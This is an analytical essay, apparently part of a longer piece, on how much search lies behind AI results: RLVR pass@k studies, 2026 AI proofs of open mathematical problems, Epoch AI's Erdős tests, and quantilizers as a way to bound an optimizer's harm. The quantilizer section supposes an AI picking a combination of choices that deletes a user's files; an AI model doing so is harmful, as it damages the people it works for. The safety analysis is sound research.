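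These are Karan and Du's single-answer results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO, trained on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

On MATH500, low temperature alone produced two-thirds of GRPO's improvement, and power sampling produced 87% of it. GRPO still scored higher with one sample, but power sampling had the higher pass@k for k above 1. Power sampling's largest reported single-answer win was on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini, where it scored 73.2% against GRPO's 13.4%. That result is weaker evidence, because GRPO had made the model worse at programming than its base.

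Power sampling has no evaluator, so it can succeed only where the base model already gives correct responses a higher probability than wrong ones. It makes improbable answers even rarer. If a correct response has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and a wrong one has 1 in 10, an α of 4 changes the odds between them from 1 to 100 to 1 to 100 million. The method therefore could not produce anything like move 37, although it explains a large part of RLVR's gains on ordinary benchmarks.

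### Which crossovers hold up

*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (Yang, 2026), a preprint by a single statistician, is the most careful retest so far. Yang required statistical evidence that the trained model was ahead of its base model at some number of samples and behind at a larger one. Yang tested nine public RLVR models with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer, and only one met this standard, narrowly. For the four models taken from Yue and colleagues' study, the curves all visibly crossed, but three of the crossings could have been chance.

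The crossings that failed the test may still be real, because the test often had little power. For one model, it would have detected a crossing of the estimated size only 14% of the time, even with 1,000 problems and 256 samples per problem.

The token limit also affected whether a crossover appeared. Base models tend to write longer answers, so a tight limit cuts off more of their answers, which are then marked wrong. For the model DeepScaleR, Yang found no crossover at 8,000 tokens, a doubtful one at 16,000 and a statistically supported one at 32,000.

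Yang then tested four models on 1,060 competition problems with a limit of about 32,000 tokens and 128 samples per problem. In the table, a problem is "lost" if only the base model solved it and "gained" if only the trained model did. The gains are calculated from Yang's figures for the losses and for the difference in pass@128.

| Trained model | Change in pass@1 | Change in pass@128 | Problems gained | Problems lost |
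| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 | 12 | 33 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 | 11 | 33 |
| AceReason-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 | 22 | 14 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 | 21 | 22 |

Of the four models, only the two smaller ones had supported crossovers. Some of these gains and losses are luck, since a model whose chance of solving a problem stays at 1% will still fail all 128 samples 28% of the time.

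*What Broke & Why* (2026) overstates one such result. It presents a test of Qwen3-14B as decisive evidence that reinforcement learning only sharpens, because pass@64 fell from 0.667 to 0.633 after training. Those figures match 20 and 19 problems out of 30, so the drop may be due to a single problem.

### How training loses correct answers

In theory, reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight λ multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^(1/λ) on every problem, which would improve on the base model's pass@k at every k. Yang shows that if training also sharpens the base distribution, the outcome depends on how the wrong answers are distributed.

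Suppose the base model answers each of two problems correctly 10% of the time. On the first problem, it gives the same wrong answer the other 90% of the time. On the second, it gives each of 90 wrong answers 1% of the time. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1, without any reward, lowers the chance of a correct answer to 1.2% on the first problem and raises it to 53% on the second.

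Yang found two AIME problems that ProRL's base model solved at the same rate, 14 times in 128 attempts. ProRL solved one of them 105 times and the other not at all.

On the problems that the two smaller models lost, more than half of their answers were the same wrong answer. For nine such problems from an earlier ProRL test, Yang gave the model the first 4,096 tokens of a correct solution, and it reached the right answer only 17% of the time. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) gives a similar diagnosis, based on one model family, that training helps when the most common answer is correct and hurts when the correct answer is present but less common.

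In a controlled experiment, Yang trained one small base model with four variants of GRPO and compared them on 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 samples. At 4,096 samples they were still 10 to 17 problems behind, although a gap that small could be due to chance. A version trained on written reference solutions was 24 problems ahead of the base model.

A system that can check its answers and draw thousands of samples may do better with a less concentrated policy. AlphaGo's search likewise worked better with priors from the network trained on human moves than with priors from the stronger version trained further by reinforcement learning.

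### Claims of new abilities

ProRL (Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to show that longer RLVR training on more varied tasks lets a model solve problems its base cannot. Yang's retest doesn't support this for competition mathematics, where ProRL lost three times as many problems as it gained. But the retest covered only mathematics and some programming, so it doesn't show what ProRL gained on other kinds of task.

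*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) describes a family of artificial programming puzzles that Qwen3-4B never solved in repeated sampling. A warm-up phase with a different reward produced the first few successes for training to reinforce, much as AlphaProof's easier variants did. Training then rewarded only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly, eventually reaching nearly 100%.

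*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also finds that during ordinary RLVR, the model becomes able to solve some problems the base model failed 256 times, but loses the ability to solve a growing number of others. Training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed raised pass@256 above the base model's, while training on problems the model could already solve tended to lower it. This suggests that the loss of coverage comes partly from the choice of training problems and is not inevitable.

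Other studies find limits on what training can build from existing skills. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model learned through reinforcement learning to solve chains of three to five algebra problems, but only if its earlier training had included chains of two, even when it could already solve the individual problems. *OMEGA* (2025) reports large gains on isolated mathematical skills but accuracy near zero on most problems that needed a new strategy.

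### Too small to observe, or zero

A base model that fails on every sample may have no chance of success, or a chance too small to show up in that many samples. If all n samples fail, the 95% upper confidence bound on the probability of success is roughly 3/n.

| Samples, all failures | Highest probability still plausible | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 128 | 2.3% | 5.4 |
| 256 | 1.2% | 6.4 |
| 1,024 | 0.29% | 8.4 |
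| 4,096 | 0.07% | 10.4 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 11.7 |

Even the last row can't rule out a result as improbable as move 37 (13.3 bits). Yang makes the same point about predicting from small samples. Problems with success rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100,000 will both usually show no successes in 256 tries, but in 4,096 tries the chance of at least one success is 98% for the first and 4% for the second.

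*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) defines a new ability as solving a problem that the base model could not solve with any number of samples. Taken literally, this definition is almost impossible to satisfy, because a language model normally gives every text a probability above zero. Yue and colleagues concede that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution.

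Sampling settings can give a solution a probability of exactly zero. Yue and colleagues, like Yang, mostly used a top-p setting of 0.95, which at each step discards the least likely tokens, up to about 5% of the total probability. A solution that needs a discarded token can never appear, however many samples they draw. Setting top-p to 1 removes this zero, because it comes from the sampler.

In practice, whether training added an ability depends on how much sampling the base model would need to solve the same problems. To show that it did, researchers would need problems that the base model fails to solve in a large, stated number of samples, with top-p at 1 and enough tokens to finish. The trained model would have to solve them reliably, and a proof checker or thorough tests would have to confirm the solutions. The puzzles in *RL Grokking Recipe* come closest to meeting these conditions,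 but they are artificial.

To show that training only concentrates existing abilities, researchers would need to find valid base-model solutions to the problems that the trained model appears to have learned to solve, including the 11 to 22 per model in Yang's test. It is not enough to show that the base model solves more problems overall, because a model can gain some abilities while losing others.

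The 2026 evidence suggests that most of RLVR's improvement on standard benchmarks comes from making fairly likely answers more likely, and that the model often loses some rare correct answers in the process. But it also suggests that training can make a model reliably produce a solution that hundreds of samples from the base model failed to find, especially when easier tasks or partial rewards provide the first successes.

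## Open mathematical problems solved by general language models in 2026

The models in the pass@k studies were fairly small, and the problems had known answers. In 2026, larger general models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. OpenAI found one proof without an outside program to organize the search, and it put the token cost of ten later results at about $2,000 in total. FunSearch had needed millions of samples. But a language model can also search while it reasons, and the companies have disclosed little about their failed attempts, so a low reported cost doesn't mean that a discovery took little search.

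### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly distance 1 apart. A row of points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a rescaled grid does slightly better, with

n^(1 + C/log log n)

pairs for some constant C. The extra term in the exponent shrinks to zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could avoid this.

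OpenAI (2026) announced in May that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements of n points have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, showed that δ can be 0.014. For a million points, n^0.014 is only about 1.2, but it grows without limit as n increases.

Erdős's grid comes from the Gaussian integers, the numbers a + bi where a and b are integers. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose symmetries create many more differences of length 1. It used known theorems to show that suitable systems exist. Number theorists knew these tools well but had not expected them to matter for a question about points in a plane. A human working on this problem was therefore unlikely to find the proof, but we can't infer from this how improbable it was for the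 model.

Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. OpenAI says the model is general-purpose and was not trained specifically for mathematics or connected to a system for searching proof strategies. The company had tried it on a "collection" of Erdős problems but did not say how many. After checking the proof, OpenAI measured how often its models solve this problem with different amounts of computation. These measurements give a success rate for this problem but not for the rest of the collection, because OpenAI chose the problem after a model had solved it.

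### The Jacobian conjecture

In 1939, Ott-Heinrich Keller posed the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial functions that send each point in a space to a point in the same space. It claims that if the determinant of such a function's matrix of first derivatives is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial function reverses the original.

On July 19, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample in three-dimensional space. He credited Claude Fable 5, one of the company's language models, according to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI's solution to a math mystery*. A computer algebra program can easily check such a counterexample by multiplying out the determinant and confirming that the function sends two different points to the same place.

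The mathematician Andrew Blumberg said the result had not changed his view of what AI can do. He said there are many polynomials, and it's "hard for people to check them all, but it's not hard for machines". A machine can easily check one candidate, but no machine could check them all. Even if every coefficient is −1, 0 or 1, there are 3⁶⁰, or about 4 × 10²⁸, functions made of three polynomials of degree 3 or less in three variables, since each polynomial has 20 coefficients. Checking just these at a billion per second would take over a trillion years.

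Fable must therefore have narrowed the candidates enormously, by reasoning about them or by writing a program that searched a promising family of them. No published account seems to show which it did, or to give the number of attempts, the number of tokens used or the cost.

### Ten results from Astra

On August 1, OpenAI published ten results from an internal version of the model it released in September as GPT-6 Astra. *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* describes them as "a selection" of results on problems whose main question had seen no progress for at least a decade. One is a new upper limit on how densely spheres can fill high-dimensional space. Another is a proof that some groups are non-sofic, meaning that permutations of finite sets cannot approximate them.

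People used Astra to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote each proof in Lean. Quartz (2026) reports that the Lean files contain no unproved steps. That makes errors in the proofs very unlikely, but someone still has to confirm that each formal statement means what OpenAI claims.

The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the total number of tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. This most naturally means about $200 per result, though Willison (2026) read it as up to $2,000 for each. Willison also pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many problems it spent money on without solving.

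General language models solved some open mathematical problems in 2026. Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that "we did try other major problems without success". He added that the company had not spent much on each problem and could have used far more computation.

Older models could apparently find at least some of the same results. thezvi reports that Sol and Fable have both since proved that non-sofic groups exist, using their ordinary chat interfaces. In eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, Alpöge claims that the public version of Fable reproduced about half of the ten advances within 24 hours, with a generic prompt and no internet access. He works for a competitor of OpenAI, and the claim still needs a public like-for-like comparison.

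If Alpöge is right, many of these proofs were not especially improbable even for an already available model. But anyone who retries the ten problems benefits from OpenAI's selection, which excludes the problems Astra failed to solve. Knowing that a problem is solvable can also help. AlphaEvolve found much better Nikodym sets after its users told it that a better size was possible.

### Anthropic's run of 650 ideas

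The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is the conjecture that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even integers, has real part 1/2. The positions of the zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread.

In August, Anthropic announced that a Claude model it had not yet released had strengthened an old theorem connected with this hypothesis. The improvement raised the share of zeros known to have real part 1/2, according to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026). Anthropic stressed that this was not a proof of the hypothesis, according to an AFP report in Gulf News, *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.

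The Ukrainian news site РБК-Україна (RBC-Ukraine), citing TechCrunch, describes a run that appears to have produced this result. An Anthropic employee without special training in mathematics asked a model to try to prove the hypothesis itself. The model directed the work for a day and a half, tried 650 ideas, and used 60 subagents (separate model instances working on parts of the task) and 31 million output tokens. Two staff mathematicians confirmed the results before anyone formalized them in Lean.

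The model spent about 48,000 output tokens on each of its 650 ideas. If the ideas were independent and only one worked, the success rate was 1 in 650, or 9.3 bits of selection. Either assumption could be wrong, since later ideas may have built on earlier ones and the final argument may have combined several. Still, 650 ideas are far fewer than FunSearch's millions of programs. Much of the search may have taken place while the model was working through each idea.

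### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

By October, an AI system had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. This is a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, and it says that the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function stay at least a fixed distance from the edge of the region where they could lie. Human experts had worked through the proof by the time Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

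On November 20, Alpöge released a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with an internal version of Claude. He published it as about 17 million lines of Lean, with a four-page note. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct, on four grounds:

1. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis, which is part of Mathlib, Lean's mathematics library.
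2. Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
3. Two independent tools had confirmed that the code proves exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, had accepted the exported proof.

Other claims about the hypothesis have been checked less. Root.cz's *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %* describes a shorter version of the proof and an extension by Axiom Math. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* covers a separate proof by Alessandro Masullo, a Stanford mathematician who used no AI.

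| Claim | Status in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | The Lean and Mathlib communities have certified the statement and the proof |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis (Alpöge and Claude) | The joint certification covers only the original hypothesis |
| Shorter version of Alpöge's proof, 76,000 lines (Anthropic) | It has passed independent computer checks |
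| Extension to some Dedekind zeta functions (Axiom Math) | The code compiles but assumes three outside theorems, and nobody has confirmed that it states them correctly |
| Generalized Riemann hypothesis (Masullo), 940 pages | Mathematicians are still reviewing a draft |

Brian Conrey, a leading specialist on the hypothesis, told AFP that he didn't think "any human was about to find" Alpöge's proof. But if Masullo's draft is correct, a person was about to prove the same theorem in a different way, so the strangeness of Alpöge's proof doesn't make the result improbable.

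The proof's original length of 17 million lines is similarly misleading, since Anthropic's researchers and Claude cut it by 99.6% within five days.

Alpöge also did part of the search himself. In the note, quoted at length in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he writes that he combined two quite different ideas in a simpler setting and then guided Claude to a similar situation for the full problem. The argument descends from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a related statement. Stepanov relied on a tool from calculus that has no direct equivalent for whole numbers, so the argument replaces it with a chain of transformations called theta lifts.

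Claude proposed a chain of about √X lifts to bound a sum over the primes up to X. Alpöge expected this to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs", but he also asked, "And yet, what else could it be?" The number of lifts might have been an unlikely guess, or the natural choice given the rest of the approach. His account can't settle which. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*, he acknowledged that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, and that his description of them "might make zero sense".

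Nobody else can fully judge those parts yet either. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo is writing a 265-page guide, but a central part of the argument still depends on the code, according to Infobae's *Un matemático de Anthropic usó Claude para demostrar la hipótesis de Riemann* (2026).

The only disclosed information about the effort is a timeline that Claude compiled, which runs from October 6 to November 16. No figures for attempts, tokens or cost seem to be public. Globes' *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?*, citing the BBC, reports an estimate that AI companies are spending tens of millions of dollars on computing for problems of this kind. The estimate is for the companies' efforts in general, not for this proof.

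### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

The best public evidence on how much search a discovery takes comes from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress. Its *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) tested five models on the same 68 open conjectures. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, chose them as the most interesting and difficult that remained open, before any of the models tried them. Each model had one attempt per conjecture, limited to $300 of tokens and 72 hours, to prove or disprove it in Lean without human help.

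A pre-release version of Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. The other four models, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1, solved none.

One of Astra's two solutions concerned infinite graphs, which are infinite networks of points joined by edges. Suppose you can take any finite part of such a graph, remove a few edges, and color its points with two colors so that no remaining edge joins points of the same color. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that the whole graph could still need infinitely many colors, even if the number of edges to remove grew extremely slowly with the size of the part. Astra proved that three colors always suffice when this number grows slowly enough.

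Epoch AI then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different settings. Astra solved three more conjectures.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 74 (coloring infinite graphs) | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47–$271 |
| 126 (prime factors of sums) | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154–$249 |
| 1 (sets with distinct subset sums) | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
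| 548 (trees inside graphs) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 (exponents for bipartite graphs) | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, so its chance of solving it is probably above 60%, which is less than one bit of selection. It solved problem 126 in all four attempts, so its chance there is probably at least 47%, or about one bit. Neither problem required heavy sampling from outside the model. The estimates for the last two problems are much less certain, because one success in three attempts is consistent with a chance anywhere from about 2% to 86%.

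Astra could also succeed by finding any of several proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression is that the six solutions to problem 74 use three different arguments among them, and that the four solutions to problem 126 also use three.

Epoch AI completed 172 attempts on 56 of the other conjectures, which is most of them, and every attempt failed. About three attempts per conjecture is too few to distinguish a 10% chance of success from a one-in-a-million chance.

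The requirement to use Lean probably lowered the scores. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), OpenAI's unit distance proof took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the proof used. A model with a correct argument could have reached its spending limit while formalizing it.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures by October 29. Many of the solutions were among the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. AI could therefore solve some of the conjectures on which Astra failed, though it is unclear how much of the difference came from a better model and how much from a larger search.

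### Search inside a chain of reasoning

A single attempt in Epoch AI's test could last for hours. Astra could try an approach, abandon it, run calculations in Python, delegate work to subagents and submit drafts to Lean. Counting the whole attempt as one sample doesn't show any search that took place within it.

Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of thinking of the right approach each time it starts over, and can recognize the right one when it sees it. If its chain of reasoning has room for 700 approaches, it will succeed about half the time. That success is 1 bit of selection relative to a base policy that produces whole chains of reasoning, and 10 bits relative to one that produces single ideas.

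In AlphaGo, policy and search were easy to distinguish because the tree search was a separate program. A reasoning model generates, evaluates and selects ideas within the same output. OpenAI's statement that it used no system for searching through proof strategies therefore rules out only search run outside the model.

A full transcript would let researchers count the approaches a model abandoned. Epoch AI has published some transcripts of Astra's solutions. OpenAI released an abridged version of the model's reasoning for the unit distance proof, and narrations the model wrote for the ten Astra results. Neither the abridged version nor the narrations are suitable for this count, because a summary can leave out most of the abandoned approaches.

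### Search during training

Search can also happen in advance, during training, as it did in AlphaZero's self-play. The $2,000 for the ten Astra results doesn't include the cost of any such search. As thezvi notes, a full price would include part of the cost of developing Astra.

Epoch AI's data suggest that the model matters more than the budget, at least for the two easiest conjectures. All ten of Astra's solutions to problems 74 and 126 cost less than $300, while each of the other four models failed once on both problems. If all five models were equally able, the chance of such a one-sided split would be 1 in 210 for problem 74 and 1 in 70 for problem 126. Sol could also generate about twice as many tokens as Astra for the same money.

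These results don't show whether Astra's advantage over Sol came from better training or a larger network. Because Sol had only one attempt at each problem, they also don't show whether training gave Astra a new ability or raised the probability of proofs that Sol could already produce.

A model may also have learned part of a solution from its training data. In October 2025, OpenAI researchers announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only found existing papers that Bloom had missed, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. Choosing conjectures with no known solution prevents this kind of error, but it doesn't show how close the literature had already come to one.

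### Selection over problems

Companies can also search across problems by trying many and reporting only the ones that worked. The proofs are still valid, but omitting the failures makes the model look more reliable than it is and the results look cheaper than they were. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a 2026 lecture in which Terence Tao complained that "successes are announced and failures are not".

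Astra's solutions to the five conjectures cost about $1,600, or roughly $320 each, counting only the cheapest successful attempt at each conjecture. Epoch AI spent over $220,000 across all attempts, which is about 140 times as much, or $44,000 per solved conjecture.

OpenAI's $2,000 would be about $4,000 at Astra's prices, or $400 for each of the ten results. That is close to Epoch AI's figure for successes alone, although Epoch AI's costs include writing the proofs in Lean and OpenAI's do not. If OpenAI spent as much on failures relative to successes as Epoch AI did, the ten results would have cost more than half a million dollars. OpenAI's ratio could be much lower, since Bloom deliberately picked very hard problems and Epoch AI kept returning to the ones Astra had failed to solve.

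How people choose problems also affects the success rate. In the second round of First Proof, another test that Adamczewski and Bloom describe, mathematicians supplied ten problems they had already solved with short, unpublished proofs. At least one of four AI systems got a passing grade on seven of them. Each of those problems was known to have a manageable solution, whereas an open conjecture may not have one.

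To estimate the bits of selection behind the unit distance proof, the Jacobian counterexample, the ten Astra results or the Riemann proof, an outsider would need the number of problems tried, the number of attempts at each, and the full transcripts, including those of the failures. The prompts would show how much guidance people gave. Without this information, nobody outside the companies can tell whether these discoveries took less search than FunSearch's or AlphaProof's, or whether the search is now done in ways that are harder to count. Nor can they tell how likely the same models would be to solve the next famous problem they are given.

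## What a quantilizer could have found in these cases

AlphaGo, FunSearch and the other systems kept whatever scored highest. A quantilizer instead picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of its base distribution. This rule provides its safety guarantee, but it also means that a quantilizer would have produced some of those systems' results only occasionally.

### The guarantee and its proof

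Let D(a) be the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The quantilizer discards everything outside the top fraction q and scales up the rest so that the probabilities add up to 1. An action it keeps becomes 1/q times as likely as before, and an action it discards gets zero. An action on the boundary falls somewhere in between. So for every action

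Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

Now suppose each action also has a cost c(a), a harm that the evaluator doesn't measure. Nobody needs to know the costs, but none of them may be negative. The quantilizer's expected cost is

Σ Q(a) · c(a) ≤ Σ D(a) · c(a) / q

and the right-hand side is 1/q times the expected cost of the base distribution. This is Taylor's guarantee. In MIRI's summary, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 costs at most 10 times as much as its base, and one with q = 0.01 at most 100 times as much.

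The proof holds for any evaluator, however inaccurate. Suppose the only harmful action in the base distribution does $10 million of damage and has a probability of 1 in a million. The expected damage under the base distribution is $10, so a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has an expected damage of at most $1,000. A maximizer whose evaluator rates that action highest would take it every time.

The cap on probabilities is also necessary. If a policy made some action more than 1/q times as likely as the base policy does, it would break the guarantee whenever that action was the only harmful one. The quantilizer is the best policy under the cap because it gives the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows.

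A commenter on the LessWrong post *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this optimality result more important than the idea of staying close to a safe policy, since training language models on human ratings usually already penalizes KL divergence from the base model. A limit on KL divergence is much weaker than the quantilizer's cap. Suppose a policy raises the probability of one action from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 and scales down everything else. The new policy is only 0.08 nats from the base, but that action is now 10,000 times as likely. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 is 4.6 nats from its base, yet it can't make any action more than 100 times as likely.

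The requirement that costs can't be negative excludes some realistic situations. Carey extended the guarantee to cases where the unmeasured part of an action's value can be positive, up to some limit c. If that part averages at least −k under the base, its average under the quantilizer is at least

−k/q − c · (1/q − 1)

With k = 1, c = 0 and q = 0.01, the bound is −100. With c = 1 it is −199, and if hidden benefits have no limit, there is no guarantee. This is because the large hidden harms of some ordinary actions may be cancelled out on average by equally large hidden benefits of others, and a quantilizer could happen to select the harmful actions without the beneficial ones.

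### Move 37 and rarer results

AlphaGo's policy for predicting human play gave move 37 a probability of about 1 in 10,000. If the evaluator rated it above every other move, a quantilizer over human play would choose it with probability 0.0001/q, up to a maximum of 1. The same calculation applies to a result that a model produces once in a million independent samples.

| q | Largest possible increase in expected cost | Chance of a 1-in-10,000 result | Chance of a 1-in-a-million result |
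| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 10 times | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 0.01 | 100 times | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 times | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 times | 100% | 1% |
| 0.000001 | 1,000,000 times | 100% | 100% |

A quantilizer that misses move 37 may still play well. With q = 0.01, it chooses from the 1% of human play that the evaluator ranks highest, and some of those moves may be almost as good as move 37. KataGo, a later and stronger program, rated it better to play a different exchange first. If strong players choose that exchange 5% of the time and the evaluator ranks it highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 will play it every time.

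For other results in mathematics, the chance depends heavily on what counts as one draw from the base distribution. These figures use q = 0.01 and the rough estimates from the earlier cases:

| Result | What one draw is | Chance per draw | Chance with q = 0.01 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FunSearch's I(15,10) set | One program from the first prompt | Probably below 1 in 4.2 million | Below 0.0024% |
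| AlphaEvolve's bound for the uncertainty inequality | One program from a newer Gemini model | About 1 in 2,000 or better | 5% or more |
| Claude's result on the zeros of the zeta function | One idea out of 650 | About 1 in 650 | 15% |
| Erdős problem 74 | One full attempt by GPT-6 Astra | Probably above 60% | 100% |

A quantilizer could therefore solve problem 74 with hardly any selection, although mathematicians had failed to solve it. It would almost never find the FunSearch result from the first prompt.

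Running a quantilizer repeatedly can make up for a low chance per run. If someone runs it 100 times with q = 0.01 and keeps the best output, the chance of getting a 1-in-10,000 result at least once is 63%. But keeping the best output adds a selection step, and the combined procedure can make an output up to 10,000 times as likely as it was under the base policy. If every run acts on the world, this is no safer than using a much smaller q. In mathematics, it may be quite safe, because a run that only prints a candidate proof for Lean to check has few ways to do harm.

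### One move at a time or a whole game

The guarantee covers one draw from one base distribution, so its strength depends on whether a draw is a move or a whole game. The probability of a sequence of T moves is the product of the probabilities of the individual moves. If a quantilizer chooses each move separately, each factor can grow by 1/q, so the probability of the whole sequence can grow by

(1/q)ᵀ

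A quantilizer that picks each move separately with q = 0.5 can multiply the probability of a 100-move game by up to about 10³⁰. One that draws whole games from the best half of the base distribution can at most double the probability of any game.

The stricter method performs much worse. As an invented example, suppose a player makes 100 independent moves, and human play gives each one a score spread evenly between 0 and 1, for an average of 0.50. Choosing each move from the top 1% raises the average to 0.995. Choosing the whole game from the top 1% of games, ranked by total score, raises it only to about 0.58, because even an unusually good human game contains many ordinary moves. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and this is one way that can happen.

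A rough extrapolation from AlphaGo Zero's Elo ratings suggests that its raw network would beat the version with search about once in 200,000 games. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 that drew from the raw network's whole games against that opponent would win at most about once in 2,000. To win reliably, it would need a q of about 1 in 200,000, which would make winning games about 200,000 times more likely than under the base policy. Spread over 100 moves, that increase would make each move only about 13% more likely on average. Play can therefore be very improbable overall even when each move departs only slightly from the base policy.

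Which of the two limits applies depends on how harm arises. In a series of separate games, if each choice causes its own harm and the harms add up, quantilizing each choice multiplies the total expected harm by at most 1/q. If harm depends on a combination of choices, it can increase by the much larger factor. For example, suppose writing a program takes 40 two-way decisions, the base policy is equally likely to choose either option each time, and one particular combination deletes the user's files. The base policy would write that program about once in a trillion attempts. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 on each decision would write it every time if the evaluator always scored the option leading to that combination higher, even though no single option became more than twice as likely.

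Vanessa Kosoy's *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (2018) analyzes an intermediate case using Markov decision processes (MDPs), a standard model of tasks in which each action affects the situation the agent faces next. Kosoy replaces the unknown cost of a whole plan with an unknown penalty in the reward, which essentially generalizes repeated games whose costs are independent. The best policy can then base each action on the current state alone, and an algorithm can compute that policy in polynomial time, so quantilizing is not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization. However, the file-deleting program's costs are not independent.

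### How small q can safely be

The most pessimistic view is that important results need more selection than any safe q allows. MIRI's summary partly supports this, since MIRI expects agents that avoid maximizing to come up with fewer "extraordinary and unconventional strategies", which reduces both their benefits and their risks.

No single value of q is safe for every task. If the base has expected cost c and the designer will accept an expected cost of at most r, the smallest allowed q is c/r. Demski and Garrabrant give this formula but ask how anyone would estimate c or choose r. They also caution that lowering q seems to keep improving performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

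Estimating c gets harder as q gets smaller. Suppose the designer will accept a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe per action. With q = 0.01, the base policy's chance must be no higher than 1 in 100 million. Showing this with 95% confidence by observation alone would take about 300 million actions without a catastrophe. With q = 0.0001, which a quantilizer would need to play a move like move 37 reliably, it would take about 30 billion.

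In Go and mathematics, people have better evidence of safety than observed frequencies. An unusual Go move can lose a game but has no obvious way to cause a disaster. FunSearch's programs only ranked points or vectors, and the system could isolate them while they ran. For its I(15,10) set, the central guess of 47 bits corresponds to a q of about 1 in 10¹⁴. People could justify a q that small by limiting what the programs can do, but not by counting harmless programs.

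MIRI describes a related idea of Taylor's called targeted-impact quantilization, in which the agent must have a low impact only within a specified domain. For a theorem prover, this could mean putting few limits on the search for proofs but strict limits on how the system uses computers and networks. The pessimistic view is therefore strongest where an action is useful because it changes the world, such as a new medical treatment, and people can't isolate it during testing.

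### Whether a better base distribution is enough

A more optimistic view is that a better base distribution would let a quantilizer find important results with little selection. MIRI says that quantilization depends strongly on how people specify the base, and several of the cases show how much changing the base can help. After AlphaGo Zero had trained on its own searches, its raw network was nearly as strong as the version of AlphaGo that needed search to beat the European champion. A single number in the prompt led AlphaEvolve to much better Nikodym sets.

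But a policy that performs better on average isn't always more likely to produce rare results. AlphaGo's stronger network gave its search worse priors, and some language models lost rare correct answers after training. A mild optimizer that relies on unusual but good options may do better with a weaker, more varied policy.

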